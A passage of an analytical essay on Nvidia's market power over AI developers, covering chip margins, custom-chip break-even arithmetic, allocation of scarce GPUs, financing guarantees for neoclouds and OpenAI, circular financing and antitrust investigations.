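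Nvidia's lobbying on exports is poor evidence for any one account, since almost any chip maker would want to sell in another large market. Its investments are better evidence, because the $40 billion reportedly going to OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to explain as an attempt to weaken them. Nvidia might still have wanted AI developers in general to be weaker and paid these two to stay on its chips, especially after losing so much of Anthropic's business to Google and Amazon.

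The open models Nvidia funds are a better test of these accounts. If Nvidia funded a free model that took many paying customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be acting against its interests as the dependence account describes them. A small free model for robots or medical research would fit all three accounts.

A funding crisis at a leading developer would also help distinguish these accounts. If OpenAI could not pay for its next data centres, the dependence account implies that Nvidia would try to rescue it. Under the complement argument, Nvidia could let OpenAI shrink as long as other companies bought the chips. Under Huang's rule, Nvidia would step in only if nobody else did. Nvidia could also change its mind, because losing one large customer matters much less when others are waiting for its chips.

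### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

The effect of cheap models on other AI chip sellers depends on how much of the developers' profit each seller receives. Suppose some AI use sells for $100. The developer spends $30 of this on chips that cost the vendor $15 to make, so the vendor earns $15 and the developer keeps $70. If competition then cuts the price to $30, the developer keeps nothing. The table leaves out training, and the 10% stake is only an illustration.

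| What the vendor owns | Earns when AI sells for $100 | Earns when it sells for $30 | Growth in use needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the developer | $15 | $15 | None |
| 10% of the developer | $22 | $15 | 47% |
| The whole developer | $85 | $15 | 467% |

AMD, which designs GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, has no frontier model and is closest to the first row. It would gain from any increase in AI use if customers ran some of the extra work on its chips. But AMD may also have reason to favor large developers, such as OpenAI, which has agreed to deals with it. A few big developers who could manage without CUDA might be better for AMD than a hundred small ones who all wanted it, while Nvidia has the opposite interest.

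Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which puts it nearer the second row. It also depends on Anthropic as a customer. Huang said that Trainium's growth was "100% Anthropic". He had reason to play down a competitor's chip, but if he was roughly right, the dependence account fits Amazon better than it fits Nvidia. If Anthropic could no longer afford to train new models, Amazon would lose orders from Trainium's main customer, and its Anthropic shares would lose some of their value. Nvidia also owns shares in developers, but it has many more customers for its chips.

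Google is in the third row when it sells its own Gemini models. If the price fell by 70% and use rose to 3.3 times its earlier level, the earnings of a company that only sold chips would rise from $15 to $50, while Google's would fall from $85 to $50. So Google has much more to lose from cheap models than Nvidia does.

Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, in which it has invested, and that business is closer to the second row. In the example, Google would earn $22 from an Anthropic sale and $85 from a Gemini sale. If Anthropic could not get chips anywhere else, Google would gain from supplying it only if fewer than about 26% of the resulting sales replaced Gemini sales. If Anthropic could buy from Nvidia or Amazon instead, Google would lose those Gemini sales anyway, so it would do better to supply the chips and earn the $22. That may be why Google helps a competitor to grow. Nvidia faces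 much less of a trade-off, because it earns most of its money from chips whichever developer wins the customer.

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes accelerators that compete with Nvidia's in China. Free Chinese models could help Huawei as they help Nvidia, and would help it more if they ran best on its chips. Huang told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because customers in other countries might then choose Huawei's hardware to run it. Patel doubted the advantage would last, since Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang answered that moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work, which many customers outside the big American developers would rather avoid. If Huang was right, Nvidia and Huawei would each want free models to spread and to run best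 on their own chips.

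## How much market power Nvidia has over model developers

The complement argument works only if developers cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips. Nvidia earns very high margins and sells every chip it can get made, partly because of a shortage that affects all chip makers. It has the least power over the few developers and cloud providers large enough to use other chips.

### Sales, margins and share

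A seller has market power if it can charge well above the cost of making one more unit without losing most of its customers. In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed measuring this as the price minus that cost, divided by the price. This index is zero under perfect competition. If a seller can make as many units as it likes and sets its most profitable price, the index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales the seller would lose by raising its price 1%.

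Gross margin is a rough version of Lerner's index. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, on revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. After research and other operating costs, it had $77.5 billion left, or 67% of revenue. By Lerner's formula, a 1% price rise would reduce the number of units Nvidia sells by only about 1.3%.

However, the formula assumes that Nvidia can make as many chips as it can sell. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year to January 2028 and said supply was the limit. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Kress raised the forecast to 75% in November. During a shortage, even a company with many competitors can earn a high margin, because customers cannot get enough from anyone.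 So Nvidia's margin is poor evidence of how many customers would leave if they had a real choice.

Market share is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provided more than 66% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, with most of the rest coming from Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. It works out sales mostly from company revenues and estimated chip prices. When it divides the chips among owners, it assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, even if Anthropic is using them, and every Huawei chip to Chinese customers.

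Nvidia would look even more dominant if measured by its share of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in all of 2025, while Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia's revenue also includes complete systems and other products, but its higher markup explains part of the gap.

Both of those comparisons stop at the end of 2025, but Nvidia's own figures allow a rough estimate of its GPU sales in the latest quarter. Kress said a one-gigawatt data centre could bring Nvidia about $25 billion with its Blackwell systems and $40 billion with their successor, Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion of the quarter's sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At those rates, Nvidia sold enough equipment for about 4 gigawatts. It expects a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5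 million GPUs, so 4 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million GPUs. The true number is probably higher, since many customers buy less from Nvidia than the full system.

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in roughly the same months, so TPUs would make up at most a little over a third of the two companies' combined shipments by number of chips. That is still a large share for a chip Google originally built for itself.

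### Software, yearly releases and networks

CUDA gives Nvidia power over customers who depend on other people's software. Huang told Patel that developers also value its reliability. When a program fails, they want to know that the mistake is in their own code and not in the software it runs on. A start-up with ten engineers has little reason to use a less familiar chip and deal with its bugs.

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia made $40 billion of its $89 billion in data centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers, including neoclouds, businesses and government-backed projects. Kress said many of them had no interest in designing their own chips. Huang said that even at Amazon's cloud, most of the Nvidia chips were for outside customers.

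Patel replied that many of those outside customers are large developers that can manage without CUDA. Huang said they still need help, and that the many engineers Nvidia assigns to them often make a developer's model run 50% faster, or two or three times as fast. If so, Nvidia offers them a valuable service, but a developer could hire engineers to do the same work on another chip. Patel also suggested that AI models could take over much of this work, because a computer can check whether new code is correct and fast.

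Nvidia also puts pressure on competitors by releasing a new generation of chips every year. A company that starts designing a chip today has to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling when that chip is ready. Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's 2016 and 2022 flagships implies that computation per dollar rose about 60% a year. At that pace, a chip that took two years to develop and matched today's Nvidia chip would launch with 39% of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's newest chip. Nvidia claims much bigger gains for Vera Rubin, including a cost per token 35 times lower than the previous generation's, though a vendor can choose the comparison most favorable to its product.

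Google and Amazon come close to matching Nvidia's annual schedule, although Huang said Nvidia was the only company making big leaps every year. Chiam and colleagues reported that Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production in 2025 and that its successors would follow in 2026, the same year as Amazon's Trainium3.

Networking makes Nvidia harder to replace because a large model runs on many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Nvidia sells NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a rack, and the equipment that connects racks to each other. It has also added its own general-purpose processor and, in some systems, another type of accelerator. A customer who wants a competitor's accelerator may therefore have to replace most of the rack. Selling these additional parts is also why the revenue Nvidia could earn per gigawatt rose from $18 billion two generations ago to $40 billion.

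That matters most to neoclouds and other buyers of ready-made systems, because hyperscalers can design their own networks and Google builds entire systems around its TPU.

### Buying memory and factory capacity in advance

When Patel interviewed Huang in April 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy almost $100 billion of chips, memory and packaging from its suppliers. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* put these commitments at $279 billion by August, up from $119 billion three months earlier, and attributed most of the increase to memory. By November the commitments had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*.

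For comparison, the goods Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion. If it meets its forecasts for revenue and margins, these costs will be around $200 billion in the next fiscal year. At that rate, it has promised to buy nearly two years' worth of supplies, although some of the money may pay for capacity it will use later.

Patel asked whether this was Nvidia's real advantage, and Huang agreed that few others could do the same. He said suppliers expanded their factories for Nvidia because they trusted it to sell what they made. A smaller chip maker cannot offer the same assurance, even with a better chip.

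Some of the new capacity will serve only Nvidia. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. Nvidia announced in November that Kinsus would expand its capacity dedicated to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027. The expansion does not take existing capacity from competitors, but they cannot use the new lines.

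TSMC has more influence over who gets chips than any of its customers do. Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker" for N3, the process that all the main accelerators depend on. They calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone production on N3 to AI, it could make either 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs, provided memory and packaging were available. TSMC could give that capacity to Google, and it has an interest in not depending on a single large customer.

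Memory makers have power over Nvidia too. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary memory had become about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so, so accelerator companies would probably have to pay more to get enough high-bandwidth memory. Kress told investors in August that memory prices had risen further than Nvidia expected and were still climbing. Nvidia had secured its supply, but the price reduced its margin.

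Advance buying could also hurt Nvidia, because if demand fell, it would still owe its suppliers for goods that it could not sell at current prices. The $390 billion equals about five quarters of its operating profit. Huang said that no supply-chain shortage lasts longer than two or three years, so he evidently expected this advantage to fade. Kress expects supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028.

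### The Groq deal

Groq, an American start-up, designed an inference chip called the language processing unit (LPU). The LPU keeps a model's parameters in on-chip memory, which is very fast but holds little, so a large model needs many chips. LPUs are good at answering each user quickly, while GPUs are good at serving many users at once.

In December 2025, Groq said it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. The licence was not exclusive, and Groq remained a separate company with its own cloud business. Nvidia listed a payment of $2.9 billion under Groq's name in its accounts for the quarter to July 2026.

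By August, Nvidia had a rack of these chips, the Groq 3 LPX, in full production. It said the system produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative, and that Nebius would be the first customer.

Nvidia may have paid for the Groq deal to remove a competitor. Specialised chips are most likely to beat GPUs at inference, and although anyone can still license Groq's designs, many of the people who could improve them now work for Nvidia. Nvidia may also have needed a product it did not have, which it turned into a working system within months. It still faced competition in fast inference after the deal, since OpenAI had agreed by January 2026 to buy computing capacity from Cerebras, another maker of specialised chips.

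The reported price of $20 billion also suggests that Nvidia took the threat seriously. If CUDA alone could have kept inference customers, Nvidia would have had much less reason to spend that much on a different kind of chip.

### Whether Nvidia has raised its prices

In April, Huang told Patel that Nvidia had never raised its prices in response to high demand. "If I quoted you a price, we quoted you a price," he said. Four months later, Kress told investors that price increases would take effect in the quarter beginning in late January 2027. Futurum Group reported that customers had received notice of price increases of more than 15% on some AI servers because of memory costs.

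Nvidia expects lower margins despite the increases. Kress forecast a gross margin of 71–72% for the quarter to January 2027 and 72–73% for the following year. Huang said Nvidia had been absorbing higher costs and wanted to reset expectations in one go (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*).

A lower percentage margin does not necessarily mean less profit on each chip. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If memory adds $3.40 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still makes $75, but its margin falls to 72.5%. Now suppose Nvidia instead raises the price to $115 and its margin still falls to 72.5%. Its costs must have risen by about $6.60, and it makes over $83. In the second case, Nvidia has used the shortage to earn more from each chip. The published figures do not show which case applies, especially as Nvidia is changing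 products at the same time.

Huang's distinction between higher demand and higher costs is also hard to maintain here. Kress said the AI boom was causing much of the memory shortage. When Nvidia passes on the higher price of memory, its customers pay more because demand for AI chips is high.

Nvidia could probably have charged much more, judging by what SpaceX gets for renting out computing capacity. It has also given some large customers with good credit more time to pay, and by July it was waiting an average of 60 days to be paid. At 5% interest, 60 days of free credit is equivalent to a discount of less than 1%, but customers with no bargaining power would not have got it during a shortage.

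### When a custom chip pays for itself

Patel suggested that if Nvidia's gross margin is 70%, a customer's own chip can be up to 70% worse than Nvidia's and still be worth making. Huang questioned how much the customer would really save, because companies that help design custom chips earn margins of about 65%.

They were describing two cases of the same calculation. Suppose both chips cost the same to make. Nvidia's price is that cost divided by one minus its margin, and the custom chip's price follows the same rule with its supplier's margin. The two offer equal performance per dollar when

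custom chip's performance ÷ Nvidia's performance = (1 − Nvidia's margin) ÷ (1 − supplier's margin).

The table gives the performance a custom chip needs, as a percentage of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's margin is 70% and the supplier's is zero, the chip needs 0.30 ÷ 1, or 30%. If the supplier's margin is 65%, it needs 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86%.

| Supplier's margin | Nvidia's margin 74.8% | Nvidia's margin 70% | Nvidia's margin 50% |
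|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 65% | 72% | 86% | 143% |

Huang's reply is much less persuasive at Nvidia's actual margin, because a competing chip would then break even with 72% of the performance of Nvidia's chip. The reply also assumes that the supplier earns a 65% margin on the entire competing chip. If memory made up half of that chip's production cost and the customer bought the memory directly at cost, the performance needed to break even at a 70% Nvidia margin would fall from 86% to just under 60%.

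Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices. If it reduced its margin from 74.8% to 50%, its price would fall by about half, and a custom chip from a supplier with a 65% margin would have to be 43% better than Nvidia's to break even. But if Nvidia offered the lower price to everyone, it would lose about two-thirds of its gross profit per chip to keep the few customers that had an alternative.

The calculation leaves out the cost of designing the chip. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce, which implies a price of about $21,300 at a 70% margin. If a custom chip cost the same to produce but $1 billion to design (an illustrative figure), a customer that made a million of them would add $1,000 to the cost of each and need 35% of the B200's performance to break even. A customer that made 100,000 would add $10,000 to the cost of each and need 77%.

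Weaker chips also need more space and electricity to do the same work. Suppose accelerators account for 60% of a data centre's yearly cost, roughly Epoch AI's figure for servers, and a rival chip uses the same power and space as Nvidia's. If the rival chip costs 30% as much before any supplier margin, it reduces the total cost by only 42%, so it needs 58% of Nvidia's performance to match its cost per unit of work. If the supplier takes a 65% margin, the chip needs 91%. When electricity is the scarce resource, a customer may prefer Nvidia's chips even if they cost more per unit of work, because the customer could earn more revenue from the same power supply.

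Moving software to a custom chip also costs money. If Nvidia's engineers can double the speed of a developer's model and nobody can do the same on the custom chip, the custom chip's specifications have to be twice as good to match Nvidia's performance. Public tests don't establish how large these differences are. Huang complained that Google's and Amazon's chips were missing from InferenceMAX, SemiAnalysis's open comparison of inference costs, and challenged Amazon to demonstrate the 40% saving it claims for Trainium.

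During a shortage, a developer that cannot get another Nvidia chip at any reasonable price will buy a weaker chip as long as it earns more than it costs. Strong sales of custom chips and Nvidia's own record sales are therefore both weak evidence of which chips customers prefer.

### Whether Anthropic is the only one leaving

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Nvidia more than any other developer without its own chip. Shortly before the April interview, it announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs. Patel pointed out that Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the three best models, were trained on TPUs. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without relying on Nvidia for training.

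Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that TPUs, like Trainium, would not be growing at all without it. The claim about TPUs is hard to accept, because Google uses them for most of its own AI work and was already buying them in very large numbers in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power Anthropic was using from all suppliers at the end of 2025. Anthropic may have taken a large share of those TPUs, but it would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to take them all.

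Huang could have meant only that no other outside developer would rely so heavily on custom chips. Google is making it easier for one to do so. Until recently, developers could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud, but Epoch AI noted in April that Broadcom planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. A developer or neocloud can then put TPUs in its own data centre, as it would Nvidia's GPUs. Developers using TPUs would still depend on Google, which makes a competing model, and that may put some off.

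OpenAI is the most important case for Huang's claim because it grew using Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 it agreed to use AMD GPUs requiring 6 gigawatts of power, and announced plans with Broadcom for another 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the deal progressed. That AMD had to offer such a large incentive suggests Nvidia's position is strong, but OpenAI could get it because it was a big enough customer to make AMD a serious competitor. Meta made a similar 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD in February 2026.

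When Patel raised OpenAI's plans, Huang said OpenAI was still "vastly Nvidia". In August, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. On paper, that is less than OpenAI has planned with AMD and Broadcom together. The plans cover several years, and OpenAI may not carry all of them out. Nvidia's systems are already running in large numbers, while OpenAI has yet to show that it can run much of its business on its own chip.

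Other deals since April suggest that large customers are adding suppliers without leaving Nvidia. Amazon, which makes its own Trainium chips, agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. That is roughly 250,000 a quarter, or up to a sixth of Nvidia's shipments by the estimate above. Google rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI company built its data centres with Nvidia's help. The shortage may explain some of these purchases. An analyst cited by Epoch AI thought Google had to buy more Nvidia chips because it didn't have enough TPUs.

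So Huang was right that developers were not abandoning Nvidia, but wrong to treat Anthropic as an exception. The largest developers now plan to use at least two kinds of accelerator. A developer that can move a fifth of its work to another chip can ask Nvidia for a better price without leaving it, though perhaps not until the shortage ends.

One difficulty for the complement argument is that Nvidia has the most power over small developers, which make little profit for it to take. The developers with large profits can most easily use other chips.

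### Antitrust investigations

US officials have been investigating Nvidia for years. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that they were asking whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers and penalised those that also bought from competitors. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in late October that the Justice Department was still investigating Nvidia's general business practices and separately reviewing the Hugging Face purchase.

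US law allows a company to hold a monopoly it won by making a better product, but not to gain or keep one by shutting out competitors. To bring a case against Nvidia, officials would therefore need more than high margins. They would need evidence of conduct such as giving loyal customers priority for scarce chips or requiring customers to buy networking equipment to get GPUs. Long-term supply contracts are common and usually legal, but they could cause concern if they left competitors without enough memory or packaging.

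China's market regulator has looked at networking in particular. In 2020 it conditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. In September 2025 it said a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law. It announced this during a trade dispute with the United States, so the finding is difficult to separate from politics.

Investigations can limit Nvidia's power even without a court case, because a company that expects officials to read its emails has reason to avoid threatening customers. Nishball and colleagues thought the same caution might help explain Nvidia's prices.

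### Signs that Nvidia's power is failing

The best test will come when memory and TSMC capacity are no longer scarce. If Nvidia's margin then stays above 70% while customers can freely buy TPUs and AMD's GPUs, its power comes from more than the shortage. A falling margin would also mean more then than it does now. Memory should be getting cheaper, so the fall would suggest that Nvidia was cutting prices to keep customers.

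Changes in who buys which chips could appear earlier. If Amazon or Google stopped buying Nvidia chips for their cloud customers, that would suggest those customers no longer insisted on CUDA. A neocloud filling a large data centre with TPUs would be even stronger evidence, because neoclouds need hardware they can rent to almost anyone. Another clear sign would be OpenAI training its best model on its own chip and then reducing its 12 gigawatts of Nvidia commitments.

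Nvidia might hide a price cut for some time by offering longer payment terms, free software or cheaper networking, but its supply commitments would be harder to adjust. If customers left quickly, Nvidia would have to resell or write off memory and chips it had promised to buy, and the losses would appear in its accounts.

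## Whether Nvidia's chip allocation and financing spread computing power

Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, and it does not sell to the highest bidder, so it has to decide who gets chips first. It also invests in companies that want to buy them and guarantees some of their bills. Several observers believe it uses both its chips and its money to help neoclouds grow at the hyperscalers' expense. Buyers other than hyperscalers now provide 44% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, but hyperscalers and the leading developers use many of the chips that neoclouds own.

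### The queue for chips

In April 2026, Patel told Huang that Nvidia had a reputation for dividing scarce chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure they survived. Dylan Patel made the same claim on Sequoia's podcast, where he said Huang needed to "point the allocation gun at neoclouds" and help guarantee their projects. He compared this to throwing bait into the water and seeing which fish survived. He expected many of the new companies to fail and a few to turn out to be very good.

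Huang told Patel that the premise was wrong. He said Nvidia first agrees a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build, and then fills orders first in, first out once customers place them. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first to keep its own deliveries moving. Huang said it never sells to the highest bidder. He also denied a story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner took place, but that they only had to place an order to get GPUs.

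Even a neutral queue would spread chips more widely than an auction. Dylan Patel points out that a developer with a 75% gross margin can pay twice as much for computing power and still have a 50% margin. A start-up with no profits can't do that, so Anthropic and the clouds that serve it would win many auctions. Nvidia's fixed prices give smaller buyers a chance without favouring any of them.

The queue also leaves Nvidia plenty of discretion. Nvidia has to order memory and book factory capacity long before it delivers chips, so it must judge whose forecasts to believe. The rule about data centres also helps hyperscalers, which secure land and power years ahead, and any neocloud whose building Nvidia has helped to finance.

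Nvidia could treat every order equally and still change who gets chips, because its money lets some companies place orders they could not otherwise afford. During a shortage, other buyers wait longer when chips go to those companies. Huang's account of the queue can therefore fit with his statement that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help. He said much the same about two other neoclouds, Nscale and Nebius.

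According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), the first companies running Vera Rubin racks included CoreWeave and Nebius, as well as Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These early deliveries don't settle whether Nvidia spreads computing power, because the list doesn't show how many racks each company received or when it ordered them.

### Shares, backstops and lease-backs

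A cloud company has to pay for chips before it can earn anything from them. Dylan Patel says CoreWeave sells its capacity about six months before that capacity is running, takes the signed contract to lenders, and uses the loan to pay for chips it has already ordered. SpaceX had enough money to build before selling, which is one reason it could charge much more.

Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) found in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that lenders usually wanted a five-year contract with a hyperscaler or another company with excellent credit. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on a loan that relied on Meta's credit, compared with about 10% on its ordinary bonds. A neocloud that wants to rent to start-ups for a few months at a time may be unable to borrow against the chips at all.

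According to UncoverAlpha, Nvidia has helped CoreWeave in two main ways, one of which was buying $2 billion of its shares in January 2026. Lenders typically finance 70–80% of the cost of GPUs, and the buyer pays the rest. If lenders finance 75%, an extra $2 billion of the buyer's own money can support $8 billion of purchases.

The other was a backstop, in which Nvidia promised in September 2025 to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, up to $6.3 billion, until April 2032. If CoreWeave doesn't find enough customers, the backstop becomes a lease-back, in which Nvidia rents chips it previously sold to CoreWeave. The full $6.3 billion is only about a week of Nvidia's operating profit at the latest rate, but it gives lenders a promise from a company with a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's.

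Nvidia also rents computing power from cloud companies for its own use. Hudson Labs, which summarises company filings, puts Nvidia's commitments under these agreements at $29 billion in mid-2026, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier. Some of this money goes to companies that buy Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia would need a lot of computing power anyway because it designs chips and trains models.

In July 2026 Nvidia turned the backstop into a standard programme. The first two members were Firmus, which plans to install up to 170,000 GPUs in Indonesia, and Sharon AI, which plans 40,000 in Australia. Nvidia guarantees a minimum price for their capacity, usually for six years, and takes a share of anything they earn above it.

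Nishball and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that rents out one GB300, a recent Nvidia GPU, for $6.75 an hour in the first year, while Nvidia guarantees $3.68. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 of the $3.07 difference and the cloud company keeps $5.52. If the cloud company can't find a customer, Nvidia pays the $3.68. The guaranteed price falls as the chip ages and averages $2.36 over the six years, which they consider low for the programme.

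Lenders then work out what the cloud company would earn if Nvidia were its only customer. They want those earnings to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. If a project would earn $130 million a year after running costs at the guaranteed price, the lender would allow payments of up to $100 million a year. That is enough to repay a loan of about $490 million over six years at 6% interest.

The cloud's owners take much more risk than the lenders. In the example, they earn about 25% a year if they rent to customers on one-year terms, but break even or lose a little if they have to rent to Nvidia. They would earn nearly 41% without the backstop, if they could still borrow the money.

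Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia wants to help smaller customers rent chips for shorter periods, and to have buyers beyond a few hyperscalers that have their own chips. Their view is unsurprisingly close to Dylan Patel's, since they work for his firm. The firm also sells research to lenders in this market.

Neoclouds may be less enthusiastic. The former Nebius employee whom Jarc quotes on discounts also said that neoclouds "hate this model" because it gives Nvidia so much influence over how they run their clouds. The employee added that Firmus had been close to bankruptcy when Nvidia stepped in. This is one person's view of a former employer's competitors, but the terms do make neoclouds less independent than they appear, because they buy their chips from Nvidia, rely on its credit, and give it part of their revenue.

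In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, Clark Tang, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter, calls the result a "synthetic hyperscaler". Tang notes that Nvidia now offers these companies data centre designs, software for running them, and access to finance, all of which a hyperscaler provides for itself. If Tang is right, Nvidia is spreading the ownership of data centres while gaining more control over how dozens of companies build them.

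### The biggest guarantee went to OpenAI

As of 25 October 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees but could owe up to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that, or nearly 90%, supports a data centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers in the world.

Hudson Labs lists only $3.5 billion of Nvidia guarantees to help neoclouds obtain land, power and buildings. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a larger figure, which must include other kinds of commitment.

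The Ohio guarantee covers 20 years of rent on buildings with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus. OpenAI can still use chips from AMD or Broadcom elsewhere.

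Spread over 20 years, $105 billion comes to about $103 a month for each kilowatt of equipment. Dylan Patel puts most current rents at $120–160, so the guarantee could cover most of OpenAI's rent. By Kress's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, filling the campus with Vera Rubin systems would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in sales. At a 72% gross margin, Nvidia would make about $122 billion on those sales before other costs. It could therefore still profit if it later had to pay all the rent, provided OpenAI had paid for the chips.

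This guarantee fits the dependence account better than it fits the claim that Nvidia wants to help small companies. The guarantee also weakens the hyperscalers, since OpenAI will need less capacity from Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia may care more about reducing the hyperscalers' power than the leading developers'.

Nvidia's investments follow a similar pattern. It reportedly agreed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, each far more than the $2 billion it invested in CoreWeave. The OpenAI investment replaced a plan, announced in September 2025, for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia and Microsoft announced their investments in Anthropic together in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia chips.

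Huang told Patel in April that OpenAI needed an investment on this scale because it had not yet sold shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and can now raise money from ordinary investors. It continues to use more Nvidia chips, mostly through cloud companies. Huang's policy of not picking winners does not make developers more equal when OpenAI gets $30 billion and a start-up gets far less, even if each gets what it asked for.

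Nvidia may become more cautious now that Huang has gone. CNA's *Who is Colette Kress, the interim CEO replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (2026) reports that Kress often pushed back against his riskier bets on AI. She has said that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that she also said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing.

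### Circular financing

When Nvidia invests in its own customers, some of the money can come back as revenue, which critics call circular financing. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends all the money on Nvidia's chips. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but overall it has spent $2.5 billion and received shares.

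If the developer succeeds, Nvidia has made a good investment. If it fails, Nvidia loses the $2.5 billion, and its earlier sales figures will have made demand look stronger than it was. In a shortage, Nvidia effectively loses the full $10 billion, because another customer would have paid that much for the same chips.

Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, counted $101 billion of Nvidia shareholdings in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. He also noted that customers owed Nvidia $63 billion and were taking 15 days longer to pay than before. UncoverAlpha reports that Nvidia put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April 2026. That equals 23% of its revenue for the quarter, so most of its sales must have been funded by other money.

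Borrowing weakens this reassurance. If every dollar of the $18.6 billion supported three dollars of loans, the investment and loans together could pay for $74 billion of equipment, almost as much as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. The true figure must be much lower, because some of these companies don't buy GPUs and others spend the money on staff or research. But the investment alone understates how many purchases depend on Nvidia's support.

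If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose orders and its shares in customers would lose value at the same time. It might also have to pay for unsold computing capacity and empty buildings, on top of its supply commitments. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent had this problem after 2000, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt.

Tang argues that the financing is becoming less circular because the six financial firms that agreed in August to raise more than $500 billion assess the risks independently and bring in other people's money. He also thinks the chips are better collateral than critics feared, because CoreWeave has customers for six-year-old A100 GPUs until 2029 and raised prices across its fleet by 25% in July. Tang discloses that he may own shares in the companies he discusses.

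The A100 contracts are good evidence that people want computing power, because renters have no reason to pay for old chips they don't need, but they are weaker evidence of what old chips will be worth when new ones are easy to get. The outside investors may not be entirely independent of Nvidia, since it has an option to backstop up to $125 billion of the $500 billion. If they lend only where Nvidia accepts the losses, Nvidia still carries much of the risk even though the cash comes from others.

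Circular financing is also different from fraud, and companies can do it openly. US securities regulators are investigating Nvidia's accounting, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* that the inquiry's precise subject is unclear. The inquiry therefore does not yet strengthen the case against Nvidia's investments.

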